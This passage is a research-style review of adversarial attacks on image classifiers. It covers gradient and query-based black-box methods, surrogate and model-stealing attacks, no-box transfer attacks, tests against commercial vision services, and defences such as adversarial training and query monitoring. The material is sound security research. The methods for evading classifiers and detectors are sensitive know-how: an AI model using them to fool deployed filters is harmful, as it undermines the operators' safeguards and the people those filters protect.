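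In all these explanations, transfer depends on the surrogate learning from data like the target's. Demontis and colleagues assume the attacker can't query the target or see its training data, but has a separate dataset, ideally from the same source. An attacker who can't find such data, as with the bank's fraud detector, may train a surrogate whose gradients point the wrong way.

### From existence to cost

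Even when a proof guarantees that an error is nearby, the attacker still has to find it. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the *nearest* error is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Shafahi and colleagues list computational difficulty as one way a model might escape attack even though adversarial examples exist. In practice an attacker needs only some error within the budget, which can be much easier to find. For one class of networks with random weights, *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* cites an earlier proof by Daniely and Shacham that following the gradient in small steps is enough. That proof assumes the attacker can compute the gradient, and it doesn't estimate how many queries an attacker without the weights would need.

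The theorems also measure an attack by the size of the change, which may have little to do with how hard the attack is to carry out. In the linear example, the attacker adjusts all 10,000 pixels separately, which is easy in an uploaded file but impossible on a real sign. A sticker that covers 100 pixels would have to change each of them by 1.0, the full range from black to white, to move the score as far. A malware author has to keep the altered program running. Demontis and colleagues account for such limits by restricting the attacker to a set of permitted changes, but in the inevitability theorems the attacker can change the input in any direction.

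The theory also applies to poisoning. Shafahi and colleagues mention that Mahloujifar and others used similar geometric arguments to study it, and the three factors that govern transfer also apply to poisoned training examples. Demontis and colleagues do consider poisoned examples harder to design, because predicting the outcome of training requires a two-level calculation.

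## Experiments in which the attacker has the weights or can send queries

In experiments on image classifiers, the amount of work needed to find an adversarial example depends mainly on what the attacker can see of the model. An attacker who has the weights needs a few dozen calculations on their own computer, while an attacker who sees only the model's answers may need a few hundred to several million queries.

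The difficulty of an attack also depends on its goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, such as classifying a stop sign as "yield" or "no entry". A targeted attack has to produce a specific wrong answer that the attacker picked in advance, which is harder, especially when the model has a thousand classes.

### Attacks on published weights

When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can run projected gradient descent on it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this the standard method. At each step, the attacker moves every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss, while keeping it within ε of its original value. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead moves the pixels to lower the loss for the label they want. Neither version uses training examples. To fool a road-sign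 classifier, an attacker can photograph the sign and label it by looking at it.

The calculation is also short. In their main tests, Mądry and colleagues used at most 30 steps per run on CIFAR-10 photographs and at most 100 on handwritten digits. A single step with ε = 0.3 cut an ordinary digit network's accuracy from 99.2% to 6.4%. To check whether the starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five images, and the loss nearly always ended at about the same level. They conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. Eight years later, *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls the method the standard benchmark attack.

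Developers can respond with adversarial training, which means attacking their own model throughout training and teaching it the right answers. Mądry and colleagues write the aim as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{\delta}\; L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right]$$

The inner part is the attack, which searches for the permitted change δ that raises the loss L most. The outer part adjusts the weights θ to keep even that loss low. The developers, rather than the attacker, need the training data, which appears here as pairs of an image x and its label y. Their CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 95.2% for an ordinary network of the same design. It still misclassified more than half of the attacked photographs, getting 45.8% right.

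The attacker hardly has to adapt, since the same method works on the new weights. In 2025, Vassilev and colleagues still listed adversarial training among the most promising defences, with reduced accuracy as its drawback. They also warned that researchers have a history of publishing defences after weak tests, which stronger attacks then break.

### Measuring the gradient through confidence scores

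Suppose the developers keep the weights private but their service returns a confidence score for every class. The attacker can no longer calculate the gradient but can measure it. They make one pixel value slightly brighter and send the image, make it slightly darker and send that, and compare the scores. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used this formula, known as a finite difference:

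$$\hat{g}_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

The attacker uses the returned scores to compute f, which measures how far the model is from making the desired mistake. The vector eᵢ selects one pixel value, and h is the size of the change to that value.

Estimating the gradient takes two queries per pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, three per pixel, so one full gradient takes 301,056 queries. Twenty steps of projected gradient descent would take about six million. Chen and colleagues calculated 536,406 queries per gradient for Inception-v3, an image classifier that uses slightly larger images.

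To save queries, Chen and colleagues measured 128 randomly chosen values at a time and changed the image after each batch. They also searched for a coarse pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit, which cut the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. On 150 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the untargeted attack succeeded 88.9% of the time with a limit of 192,000 measured values, or 384,000 queries. It failed on one photograph of a bagel, but they report that a targeted attack on that photograph succeeded within 20,000 rounds, or about 5.1 million queries.

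The nudge h was 0.0001, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1. The smallest brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image file is about 0.004, so a service that accepts only such files would round the nudge away. An attacker would need larger nudges, which give a less exact estimate of the gradient.

### Why a few random directions are enough

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, changed all the pixels at once. Their attacker adds a faint pattern of random noise to the image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores. Repeating this with n patterns gives the estimate

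$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n} u_i\left[P(y \mid x+\sigma u_i) - P(y \mid x-\sigma u_i)\right]$$

where uᵢ is a random pattern, σ is its strength and P is the score for class y. Patterns that raise the score count positively and patterns that lower it count negatively, so the average points roughly along the gradient. The attacker then puts the estimate into the projected gradient step as if it were the real thing.

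A rough estimate is good enough for the same reason that a rough surrogate is. In the linear sign classifier with 10,000 pixels and weights of equal size, the score moves by 1.0 if the attacker changes every pixel in the right direction, and typically by 0.01 if the attacker guesses. Measuring every pixel would take 20,000 queries. With 500 random patterns, or 1,000 queries, the estimate has the right sign for about 59% of the pixels and the score moves by about 0.18, so the attacker gets 18% of the effect with 5% of the queries. Doubling that effect takes about four times as many patterns.

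Ilyas and colleagues ran targeted attacks against Inception-v3 on 1,000 photographs, choosing a random target class for each and changing each pixel value by at most 0.05. The attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time, with a median of 11,550 queries.

An attacker can also do without the gradient. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) changes a randomly placed square of the image and keeps the change if it helps. On ImageNet, the untargeted version used 1.8 to 3 times fewer queries than the best earlier method. The attack also gets around gradient masking, a defence that makes a model's gradients useless to an attacker but leaves nearby inputs that still fool the model. Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) surveyed 164 attacks in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* and judged random searches of this kind the best available when the size of the change is capped. Gradient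 estimates tended to do better when the aim was to make the change as small as possible.

### When the service returns only a label

An operator can return only labels, without scores. Finite differences then fail, because a small change to an image of a stop sign almost always leaves the label at "stop", so the measured gradient is zero. As *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* (2025) explains, the label changes only at the decision boundary, the surface between classes, so the attacker has to search close to it.

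The first method of this kind was the Boundary Attack of 2018. The attacker starts with an image that the model already labels as they wish, such as a photograph of a speed-limit sign, and changes it in small random steps towards a photograph of a stop sign. Whenever the label changes to "stop", the attacker discards that step, which mostly wastes the query. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (2019) wastes fewer queries by estimating which direction to move in. *PopSkipJump* (2021) breaks each round into three steps.

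1. The attacker draws a line between the misread image and the original stop sign and finds the boundary by repeated halving. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line's length.
2. The attacker sends random variations of the image at that point and notes which side of the boundary each one falls on. If φ is +1 for a misread variation and −1 for a correctly read one, the direction that leads most directly away from the correct class is roughly

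$$\hat{g} \propto \sum_{i} \phi(x_t + \delta u_i)\, u_i$$

3. The attacker steps in that direction, safely into the misread region, and starts again from there. Each round usually ends closer to the original photograph.

Each answer in the second step is a single yes or no, but the sum works much like the average over random patterns that an attacker who can see scores would use.

Ilyas and colleagues instead built a substitute for the missing score by adding random noise to an image many times and counting how often the model returned the target label. The deeper an image lies inside the "speed limit" region, the more often it keeps that label under noise. They then estimated the gradient of this count, which required many queries for each evaluation of the substitute score.

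They also attacked a service that returned only the top label and its score. The attacker starts with a photograph of the target class and gradually blends in the original image, while making sure the service still returns the target label. They used this method for what they describe as the first targeted attack on Google Cloud Vision. This commercial service had several thousand classes, returned at most ten per query, and didn't explain what its scores meant. The attack requires no extra data except one picture of the target class.

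The table compares attacks on Inception-v3. The white-box attack is the Carlini–Wagner method, which Chen and colleagues ran for comparison.

| Attack | What the attacker sees | Goal | Queries per image | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | weights | any wrong label | 0 | 100% |
| Finite differences, pixel by pixel | all scores | any wrong label | up to 384,000 | 88.9% |
| Random directions | all scores | chosen label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% |
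| Blending from the target class | top label and its score | chosen label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% |
| Noise in place of scores | top label | chosen label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% |

Chen and colleagues tried to keep the total change small, while Ilyas and colleagues capped the change to each pixel value, so the first two rows are not strictly comparable with the rest. The last three rows share a network, a goal and a limit on pixel changes, although the label-only test used 100 photographs instead of 1,000. Hiding all the scores made the attack take about 230 times as many queries.

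Much of that protection has since gone. Vassilev and colleagues write that recent black-box techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. They cite only one paper for this, on Bayesian optimisation, and don't specify the goal or the perturbation budget, so the figure may describe an easier task than a targeted attack on a model with 1,000 classes. But newer work also suggests that attacks need fewer queries than before. *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks* reports using queries more efficiently than 13 earlier methods on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and a model that matches images to text. One version of its attack uses a surrogate to suggest promising directions. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) addresses budgets below 100 queries, where it says earlier methods tend to start in a poor direction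 and have too few queries left to correct it.

Claims that a new attack beats earlier ones deserve some caution. When Suya and colleagues gave a supposedly weaker attack the same help from surrogate models that its rival had, the rival's advantage disappeared. Their best attack using only the top few scores also did worse than existing attacks that used only the label. Attackers can always ignore the scores, so returning a few probably gives them little extra help, and hiding them all protects the model less than the 2018 figures suggest.

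Some classifiers give random answers near the boundary, and one misleading answer during the halving step sends the search into the wrong half of the line. *PopSkipJump* adapts HopSkipJump to such classifiers.

### Query limits and detection

Ilyas and colleagues report that Clarifai, a company that sold image classification, charged at least $2.40 per 1,000 queries at the time, after the first 2,500. At that rate, the median attack using scores would cost about $22 per image, and the median attack using only labels about $6,500. An attack that needed fewer than 1,000 queries would not incur this charge.

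A cap on queries therefore works only if it is low. A limit of 10,000 per account would have stopped the typical attack in every query-based row of the table, but it would not stop an attack that needs 1,000. Some attackers can send as many queries as they like. Suya and colleagues give the example of a model that runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a protected part of the processor that hides the weights.

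Operators can also look for suspicious queries. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) distinguishes "bad" queries, which are those the system flags as the material it is meant to catch. If the classifier screens uploads for banned images, a few bad queries may be enough to get an account closed. Finding the boundary by repeated halving takes ten queries, but several of them will probably be bad, so an attack that uses few queries can still get many accounts closed. The attacker can instead start on the permitted side and move towards the boundary in small steps until a query is flagged. This produces only one bad query, but may take up to 1,000 queries in all to reach the same precision.

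Another sign of attack is repetition. Attackers who estimate gradients or search for a decision boundary send hundreds or thousands of near-copies of one photograph, which ordinary customers rarely do. An operator could store a compact fingerprint of each recent image and flag any account that keeps sending close matches. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, point out that attackers can spread their queries over several cooperating users. This defeats a detector that checks each account separately. A detector that compares images across all accounts can still find the repetition, but it takes more computation and is more likely to flag innocent people who upload the same popular picture. Attacks that use fewer than 100 queries also leave less repetition to find.

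### Training a surrogate on the target's answers

Papernot and colleagues used their queries to train a surrogate model instead of sending the target thousands of versions of the image they wanted to attack. They then designed the adversarial examples on the surrogate without contacting the target again. Vassilev and colleagues describe this method as using scores, but the attacker in the original paper uses only labels. Amazon's service returned probabilities, which the researchers discarded.

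The attacker begins with a small set of images of the right kind, such as ten examples of each digit, and asks the target to label them. They train a surrogate on the answers. For each image, they then calculate which small change would most affect the surrogate's score for the label the target gave, make that change, and ask the target to label the result. In symbols, each round enlarges the set S by

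$$S_{\rho+1} = \left\{x + \lambda \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(J_F[\tilde{O}(x)]\right) : x \in S_\rho\right\} \cup S_\rho$$

where Õ(x) is the label the target gave, J_F holds the gradients of the surrogate's scores, and λ is the step size. The set doubles each time, so n starting images and ρ rounds take n × 2^ρ queries. The new images explore the places where the surrogate's answers are changing, which are the places where it most needs to match the target. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying images of random noise, and the surrogates learned nothing useful from them.

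The researchers tested the method on models hosted by three companies and on their own road-sign classifier. In the table, "success" is the share of adversarial examples that the target misclassified at ε = 0.3. The query counts for MetaMind and the road signs are calculated from the doubling rule.

| Target | Starting images | Queries | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMind, digits | 150 from the test set | 9,600 | 84.24% |
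| MetaMind, digits | 100 drawn by hand | 6,400 | 78.72% |
| Amazon, digits | 100 from the test set | 800 | 96.19% |
| Amazon, digits | 100 from the test set | 2,000 | 95.83% |
| Google, digits | 100 from the test set | 800 | 88.94% |
| Google, digits | 100 from the test set | 2,000 | 97.72% |
| Own network, road signs | 500 or 1,000 from the test set | 32,000 or 64,000 | 64.24% to 69.03% |

The result with hand-drawn digits is the most relevant to an outsider. The researchers drew the digits on a laptop's trackpad, so nothing in the starting set came from the target's dataset, yet the attack's success rate fell by only about six points. The surrogate trained on them classified only 67% of test digits correctly. A road-sign surrogate with 60% accuracy likewise produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from surrogates with 71%. An attacker needs a surrogate whose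 decision boundaries are similar to the target's, but it can otherwise be a poor classifier.

The commercial results are weaker evidence than they look. Papernot and colleagues uploaded a public set of digits to the three companies' services, which automatically trained the target models on it, so no private training data was involved. Amazon's model was a logistic regression, a simple linear model that is particularly easy to fool. The misread images probably also include the roughly 8% that the Amazon and Google models got wrong without any attack.

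The perturbation budget was also large, at six times the one Ilyas and colleagues used. Digits remain readable under it mainly because they are nearly black and white. Mądry and colleagues note that an attacker who is allowed to change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image a uniform grey.

Chen and colleagues got much worse results from surrogates. They trained the surrogates from 150 images and gave them the same design as the target, but only 40.6% of untargeted attacks fooled a digit network, even at ε = 0.4. For targeted attacks, the best rate was 26.7% on digits and 11.5% on CIFAR-10. Their own pixel-by-pixel method, which queries the target, reached 98.9% and 96.8% on the same targeted tasks. Querying the target is therefore much more reliable, especially when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer.

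Pixel-by-pixel measurement must start over for each new image, and a single run on one digit could use up to 768,000 queries. A surrogate, by contrast, needs a few thousand queries once, after which the attacker can design any number of adversarial examples without further queries. Papernot told Communications of the ACM's *Learning Securely* that "for an adversary, sometimes just a small success rate is enough." A spammer who sends 10,000 images, for example, can accept a success rate of 40%.

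### Defences against surrogates

Adversarial training protects better against attacks made with a surrogate model than against attackers who have the weights. When Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier to resist changes of 0.3, surrogate attacks of that size succeeded only 1.31% of the time. This protection depended on training with large enough changes. After training on changes of 0.15, the classifier still misclassified 38.54% of the adversarial examples at 0.3 and 71.25% at 0.4.

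Mądry and colleagues found the same gap on photographs. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of unaltered photographs correctly. Its accuracy was 86.0% on adversarial examples designed using an ordinarily trained copy of the network, 64.2% on those designed using an adversarially trained copy, and 45.8% on those designed using the network's own weights. An attacker can therefore mount a stronger attack by training the copy adversarially, which takes more computation, but the target's weights are still far more useful than a copy.

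Surrogates do defeat some other defences. Defensive distillation, once a leading defence, trains a second network on the confidence scores of a first. It stopped direct gradient attacks on the digit network, but adversarial examples designed on an ordinary surrogate still fooled the distilled network. This was another case of gradient masking, because distillation had flattened the gradients around the training images but left misclassified inputs nearby, and the surrogate still had usable gradients for finding them.

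An attacker can also combine a surrogate with queries, which Suya and colleagues call a hybrid attack. The attacker designs a first attempt on the surrogate, sends it to the target, and uses queries to refine it if it fails. Alternatively, the attacker can train the surrogate on the target's answers to earlier attempts. The 2025 label-only attack that takes its directions from a surrogate is a hybrid attack. It gives an attacker another option when transfer alone fails against an adversarially trained model, because the queries correct the surrogate's mistakes.

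### Stealing a model without its training data

Papernot and colleagues still needed a few images of the right kind. Later work on model stealing, which means building a copy of a model from its outputs, tries to remove that requirement. *Data-free Defense of Black Box Models Against Adversarial Attacks* (Nayak, Khatri and colleagues, 2022) sorts these methods by the data the attacker starts with.

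Some thieves use proxy data, meaning images from outside the target's training set. Orekondy and others sent the target ordinary photographs and used a program that learned from the answers which kinds to send next. For the road-sign classifier, the photographs might be holiday pictures. The target has to give every picture some label or set of scores, and those answers reveal how it divides up images in general. Barbalau and others trained an image generator on proxy data, then searched for generated images that the target labelled with high confidence. Sanyal and others found that the proxy images could be synthetic or unrelated to the target's task.

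Other attacks start with no images. In the method of Kariyappa and others, the attacker alternates between training a generator and training a surrogate. The generator learns to produce images on which the surrogate and the target disagree, and the surrogate learns to copy the target's outputs on those images. As the surrogate improves, the generator has to produce different images to cause disagreement, so the surrogate gradually copies more of the target's behaviour. Zhou and others added a rule that the generated images should be spread evenly over the classes, because the surrogate might otherwise learn a lot about stop signs but nothing about speed limit signs.

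These methods need no access to the training data, but they need many queries. The generator starts from noise, from which Papernot and colleagues' surrogates learned nothing, and must learn from the target's outputs which images are informative. Several of the methods also measure disagreement between full sets of scores. Truong and others, for example, use the target's probabilities to estimate the raw outputs behind them. A service that returns only labels doesn't provide that information. Most of this research also aims for an accurate copy of the target, which is more than an attacker needs to design adversarial examples.

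Nayak and colleagues used the same technique for defence. They assumed a defender who has neither the weights nor the training data, such as a firm that buys access to somebody else's classifier. The defender first steals a surrogate, then places a filter in front of the original model. The filter splits each image into coarse shapes and fine detail, throws away most of the fine detail, where adversarial changes do the most damage, and rebuilds a clean-looking image with a second network trained on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy under a strong attack by 38.98% or 32.01% over the unprotected model, depending on the design of the attacker's surrogate. Those attackers stole a copy of the whole system, including the filter, and relied on transfer. An attacker who queries the protected system for each image would get direct feedback on which changes survive the filter.

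## Experiments in which the attacker has neither the model nor its data

The hardest test of the claim that adversarial attacks are easy to mount without the training data is the no-box setting, in which the attacker can neither inspect nor query the target beforehand. Suya and colleagues give the example of a malware author who has to get past a victim's detector without any way to query it.

Researchers have simulated this setting since 2013. The attacks' success rates range from barely better than random noise to more than 90%, partly because the methods have improved and partly because some simulated attackers had much more help than others.

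### Networks trained on separate halves of a dataset

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues ran the first test in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), the paper that coined the term "adversarial examples". They split the 60,000 training images of MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into two halves. They trained networks A and B, which had different designs, on one half, and network C, which had the same design as A, on the other. For each test digit, they found the smallest change that made A misread it, then showed the altered digit to B and C.

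The table shows the share of digits that each network misclassified. The size of a change is its root-mean-square value per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

| Change to the digits | A | B (same data, other design) | C (other data, same design) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that fools A, about 0.06 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same change enlarged to 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Random noise of size 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

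The attack raised C's error rate only from 2.1% to 5.9%. But the search stopped at the first change that fooled A, and a change that small might not fool a network with a slightly different boundary. Enlarging the change in the same direction raised C's error rate to 43%, while random noise of that size had almost no effect. Enlarged attacks designed on C made A misread 27% of the digits and B 50%.

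An attacker can therefore succeed without any of the target's training images. However, this attacker had 30,000 digits from the same collection, about as close a match as an outsider could hope for. Sharing the same images still helped, since the examples designed on A fooled B far more often than they fooled C.

### One change for many inputs

The attack on digits needs a separate calculation for every image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern of pixel changes that makes a model misclassify many different images, so the attacker can compute it once and reuse it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and others showed that such patterns exist. They adjusted a pattern until a model misclassified most of a set of sample images.

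Mopuri and others found a way to make the pattern without the sample images. They adjust it until it disturbs a public model's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, as strongly as possible. This disturbance tends to overwhelm the layers' response to whatever the photograph shows.

Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, note that even this version works better if the attacker knows how the training data are distributed. Their broader objection is that most earlier black-box attacks trained the surrogate on the same images as the target, so the two models had similar decision boundaries and the attack transferred. Someone attacking Google's Cloud Vision service has no such images and may not even know how many categories the service uses.

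Their own method takes advantage of a habit among developers. Many image classifiers start as a public model trained on ImageNet, which the developers then fine-tune, meaning that they continue its training on their own task. Huan and colleagues assume that the target has such an origin. The attacker takes the public model and alters a photograph x until the model's raw scores t no longer resemble the original ones:

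$$\max_{x'} \left\lVert\, |t(x)| \cdot \frac{t(x)}{t(x')} \,\right\rVert_2^2 \quad \text{where no pixel changes by more than } \epsilon$$

The fraction compares each score before and after the change, and the factor |t(x)| gives the most weight to the strongest scores. The attacker doesn't need to know the target's categories or have any of its images, apart from the photograph they want to alter. If fine-tuning has left the public model's inner workings mostly intact, a change that disrupts the public model should also disrupt the fine-tuned one.

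Huan and colleagues tested their attack on CIFAR-10, Caltech101 (photographs of objects in 101 categories) and a private set of insurance images showing cosmetics, allergic skin and medical records. They allowed changes of up to 10 brightness levels out of 255. On Caltech101, the attack fooled the targets 29.2% of the time on average, compared with 23.2% for Mopuri's universal pattern and 21.2% for Moosavi-Dezfooli's.

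Those figures assume that the attacker picked the same public model as the developers. Across all three datasets, the average fooling rate was 25.9% with the right public model and 15.0% with a wrong one. Huan and colleagues call these rates "alarmingly significant", but the targets misclassified an average of 11.6% of the images before any attack. If the fooling rates include those images, as the paper's comparison suggests, an attack using the wrong model added only three or four percentage points.

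### A surrogate trained on twenty images

Li, Guo and Chen (2020), in *Practical No-box Adversarial Attacks against DNNs*, tested an attacker who doesn't have the public model either. This attacker has at most 20 labelled images from two classes, including the image to be altered. For the road-sign classifier, that could mean ten photographs of stop signs and ten of speed-limit signs.

An ordinary classifier trained on so few pictures memorises them. Li and colleagues found that such surrogates labelled only 64% to 68% of new images correctly, compared with 50% for guessing between two classes, and that adversarial examples made with them transferred badly. So they used auto-encoders, networks that compress an image and then rebuild a picture from the compressed version.

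In their best method, the attacker picks one photograph from each class as a prototype. Whenever the network receives a stop sign, it has to output the stop-sign prototype, and likewise for speed-limit signs. Training minimises

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left[(1-y_i)\,\lVert D(E(x_i)) - x^{(0)}\rVert^2 + y_i\,\lVert D(E(x_i)) - x^{(1)}\rVert^2\right]$$

where E compresses the image, D rebuilds it, yᵢ is 0 or 1 depending on the class, and x⁽⁰⁾ and x⁽¹⁾ are the prototypes. To produce the right prototype, the network must learn to tell the classes apart, and each training image gives it a whole picture to match instead of one label. These surrogates classified 73% of new images correctly.

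The attacker then alters the stop sign so that the rebuilt picture moves away from the stop-sign prototype and towards the other one. A second stage strengthens the change's effect on the compressed version. Li and colleagues also tried training the network to turn a rotated image upright or to reassemble one cut into four tiles, neither of which needs labels.

The table shows the average accuracy of eight ImageNet classifiers under attacks that could change each pixel value by up to 0.1. Lower accuracy means a more successful attack.

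| How the attacker got the surrogate | Training images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 20 | 81.3% |
| Ordinary auto-encoder | 20 | 57.8% |
| Reassembling tiles | 20 | 46.0% |
| Undoing rotation | 20 | 45.4% |
| Prototypes, one pair | 20 | 33.9% |
| Prototypes, 20 pairs | 20 | 31.3% |
| Public ResNet-50 | 1.2 million | 36.3% |

Surprisingly, the attack using 20 images did better than the one using a ResNet-50 trained on 1.2 million, even though the ResNet-50 learned from the same dataset as the targets. But a change of 0.1 is about 26 brightness levels out of 255, more than three times the limit common in CIFAR-10 experiments, and large changes transfer more easily.

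In a test on Clarifai's commercial celebrity-recognition service, extra training data seemed to help the attacker more when the limit on changes to the image was tighter. Li and colleagues trained each surrogate on ten photographs of two people. With changes of up to 0.1, these surrogates reduced the service's accuracy from 100% to 15.4%, almost as low as the 14.3% they achieved with a face-recognition model trained on millions of images. With a limit of 0.08, accuracy was 33.7% with the small surrogates and 21.9% with the large one.

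The method also requires the attacker to train a new surrogate for every image, in up to 15,000 steps, and it is untargeted. But it needs very little data. Li and colleagues report that the attack still works reasonably well with ten images or even two.

### What "no data" can mean

The attackers in these experiments all lacked the training set, but they had very different substitutes for it. The taxonomy that Suya and colleagues built from their survey classifies each attack by whether the attacker can query the target while preparing, what the target's answers contain, how closely the attacker's initial data match the target's, and whether those initial data are enough to train a useful model.

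They judge overlap by the kind of data, not by individual files. The overlap is complete if the attacker's images come from the same distribution as the target's and have the same labels, even if the two sets share no images. The attacker who trained on half of MNIST therefore had complete overlap without access to the other half. Someone who photographs local road signs to attack a road-sign classifier is in nearly the same position. Someone who uses holiday photographs to attack a classifier of medical scans has no overlap.

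Suya and colleagues count an attacker who downloads a public model as having no data of their own, but they judge how well the attacker is matched to the target by the data used to train the public model. By that standard, many attacks described as "data-free" depend on a large and highly relevant dataset that somebody else collected. Among attacks that make no queries, researchers have studied this situation most.

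Researchers have studied attackers with no relevant data much less. Some train a generator to turn ordinary images into adversarial ones, and Naseer and others used this approach for cross-domain attacks, in which the surrogate's training data come from a different domain than the target's. A surrogate trained on unrelated images can still learn some general image structure, which may be enough for an attack on another model to work. However, Suya and colleagues report that attacks do better with partial overlap between the two sets of training data than with none, and that removing a high overlap can reduce success considerably. They found only one successful attack that used no queries, auxiliary data or public model, and it worked by manipulating an image's frequencies.

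Suya and colleagues' table has 24 combinations of access and data, and they found no published attacks for half of them. The empty cells include every case in which the attacker has plenty of data that match the target's only partly or not at all. They think this may be the most realistic case, because anybody can collect large numbers of somewhat similar images from the web. The experiments are therefore good evidence that attackers can manage without the training set, but much weaker evidence that they can manage without similar data.

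### Knowing when to stop

Suya and colleagues also reran transfer attacks under equal conditions. Papers on transfer usually give each attack the same number of steps, about ten for untargeted attacks and 40 for the few targeted ones, but an attacker would care about running time. One fast method fooled its target in fewer than 20% of targeted attempts after 40 steps but in nearly 80% when it ran for longer. It also overtook a rival that had looked better with the same number of steps but took about twice as long per step.

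The rerun also showed that a blind attacker, unlike other attackers, has trouble knowing when to stop. Attacks fooled the surrogates almost every time within a few steps, while success against the target was still low and rising, so an attacker who stopped as soon as the surrogate gave the wrong answer would stop too early. But running longer isn't always better. Against one adversarially trained target, success peaked after about ten steps, although the surrogate's loss kept rising until the end. Suya and colleagues know of no measurement on the surrogate that reliably shows when to stop.

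Feedback from the target would solve this. In a hybrid attack that started from attempts designed on four surrogate models, the Square Attack needed an average of 117 queries per image instead of 2,317.

### Tests on commercial image services

In most laboratory experiments, the surrogate and the target learned from the same public dataset. Commercial services are a more realistic test because outsiders know neither their data nor their design. In *Transfer Attacks Revisited*, Mao, Fu and colleagues (2022) ran a large test on Google Cloud Vision, Amazon's AWS Rekognition, Baidu and Alibaba. They trained surrogates on ten ImageNet classes with about 500 photographs each. They then combined different surrogates and attack methods into 180 set-ups and applied each to the same 200 photographs.

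These services return several labels with confidence scores, so Mao and colleagues had to define success. They ignored labels below a confidence threshold and measured how often the correct label was missing and how often the surrogate's wrong label appeared. The table gives averages over the set-ups that used ResNet surrogates.

| Service | Correct label missing | Surrogate's wrong label present |
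|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2% | 10.0% |
| Baidu | 19.3% | 2.9% |
| Amazon | 7.1% | 3.8% |
| Alibaba | 6.4% | 9.7% |

Alibaba's second figure can be higher than its first because a service may return both the correct label and the wrong one. A photograph of a dog might be labelled both "dog" and "cat", which counts only in the second column. That column is also a loose measure of a targeted attack, because in most of the set-ups the attacker took whichever wrong label the surrogate produced instead of choosing one.

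Mao and colleagues describe these averages as what an inexperienced attacker could expect from a random set-up. Someone who chose well would do better, but the advice from laboratory studies on how to choose proved unreliable. Demontis and colleagues had recommended simple surrogates. In this test, ResNets with 18, 34 and 50 layers did equally well on objects, and a two-layer network like one Demontis and colleagues had used was only about 15% accurate. Attacks that took a single step along the surrogate's gradient transferred better than more thorough ones, presumably because the thorough ones exploited quirks of the surrogate that the services didn't share.

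One result suggests that clever design had little to do with some of the successes. Mao and colleagues made every pixel value 0.1 brighter or darker at random, and tried up to 1,000 such patterns until one fooled the surrogate. Their method used no gradients, yet the images led to a missing label 39.1% of the time on Google and 36.7% on Baidu, higher rates than many of the gradient attacks achieved. Because the surrogate helped select the patterns and there was no comparison using unselected noise, it is hard to say how much of the effect came from the surrogate and how much from degrading the image.

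Tests of newer methods are often much smaller. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 images to test an untargeted attack on Baidu and reports success rates at least 5% higher than those of competing methods, where 5% is about three images.

### Choosing the wrong answer in advance

Targeted attacks used to transfer poorly, because they have to reach a particular region of a model that the attacker has never seen. Mao and colleagues cite an earlier laboratory finding that such attacks almost never work on another model, and their own success rates were only slightly higher, at 3% to 10%.

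Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *S4ST*, explain the failures as overfitting. The surrogate soon becomes almost certain of the chosen label, its gradient fades, and further steps only exploit details peculiar to that surrogate. Their remedy is to transform the image at random before each step, so that the attack has to work on many versions of it. Leaving out a smoothing operation, each step is

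$$g_{i+1} = \mu g_i + \frac{\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(T(x_i)), y_t)}{\lVert \nabla_x \mathcal{L}(f(T(x_i)), y_t) \rVert_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\left(x_i - \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\right)$$

where f is the surrogate, y_t is the chosen label, T is the random transformation and g is a running total of past gradients, with μ controlling how much of the past it keeps. The transformation enlarges or shrinks separate blocks of the image, and may also flip it or change its colours. Changes of scale helped most. Liu and colleagues attribute this to a standard part of training, in which developers crop and resize their photographs at random so that a model learns to recognise objects at any size. Since nearly all image models learn this, an attack that survives rescaling on one of them is likely to work on others.

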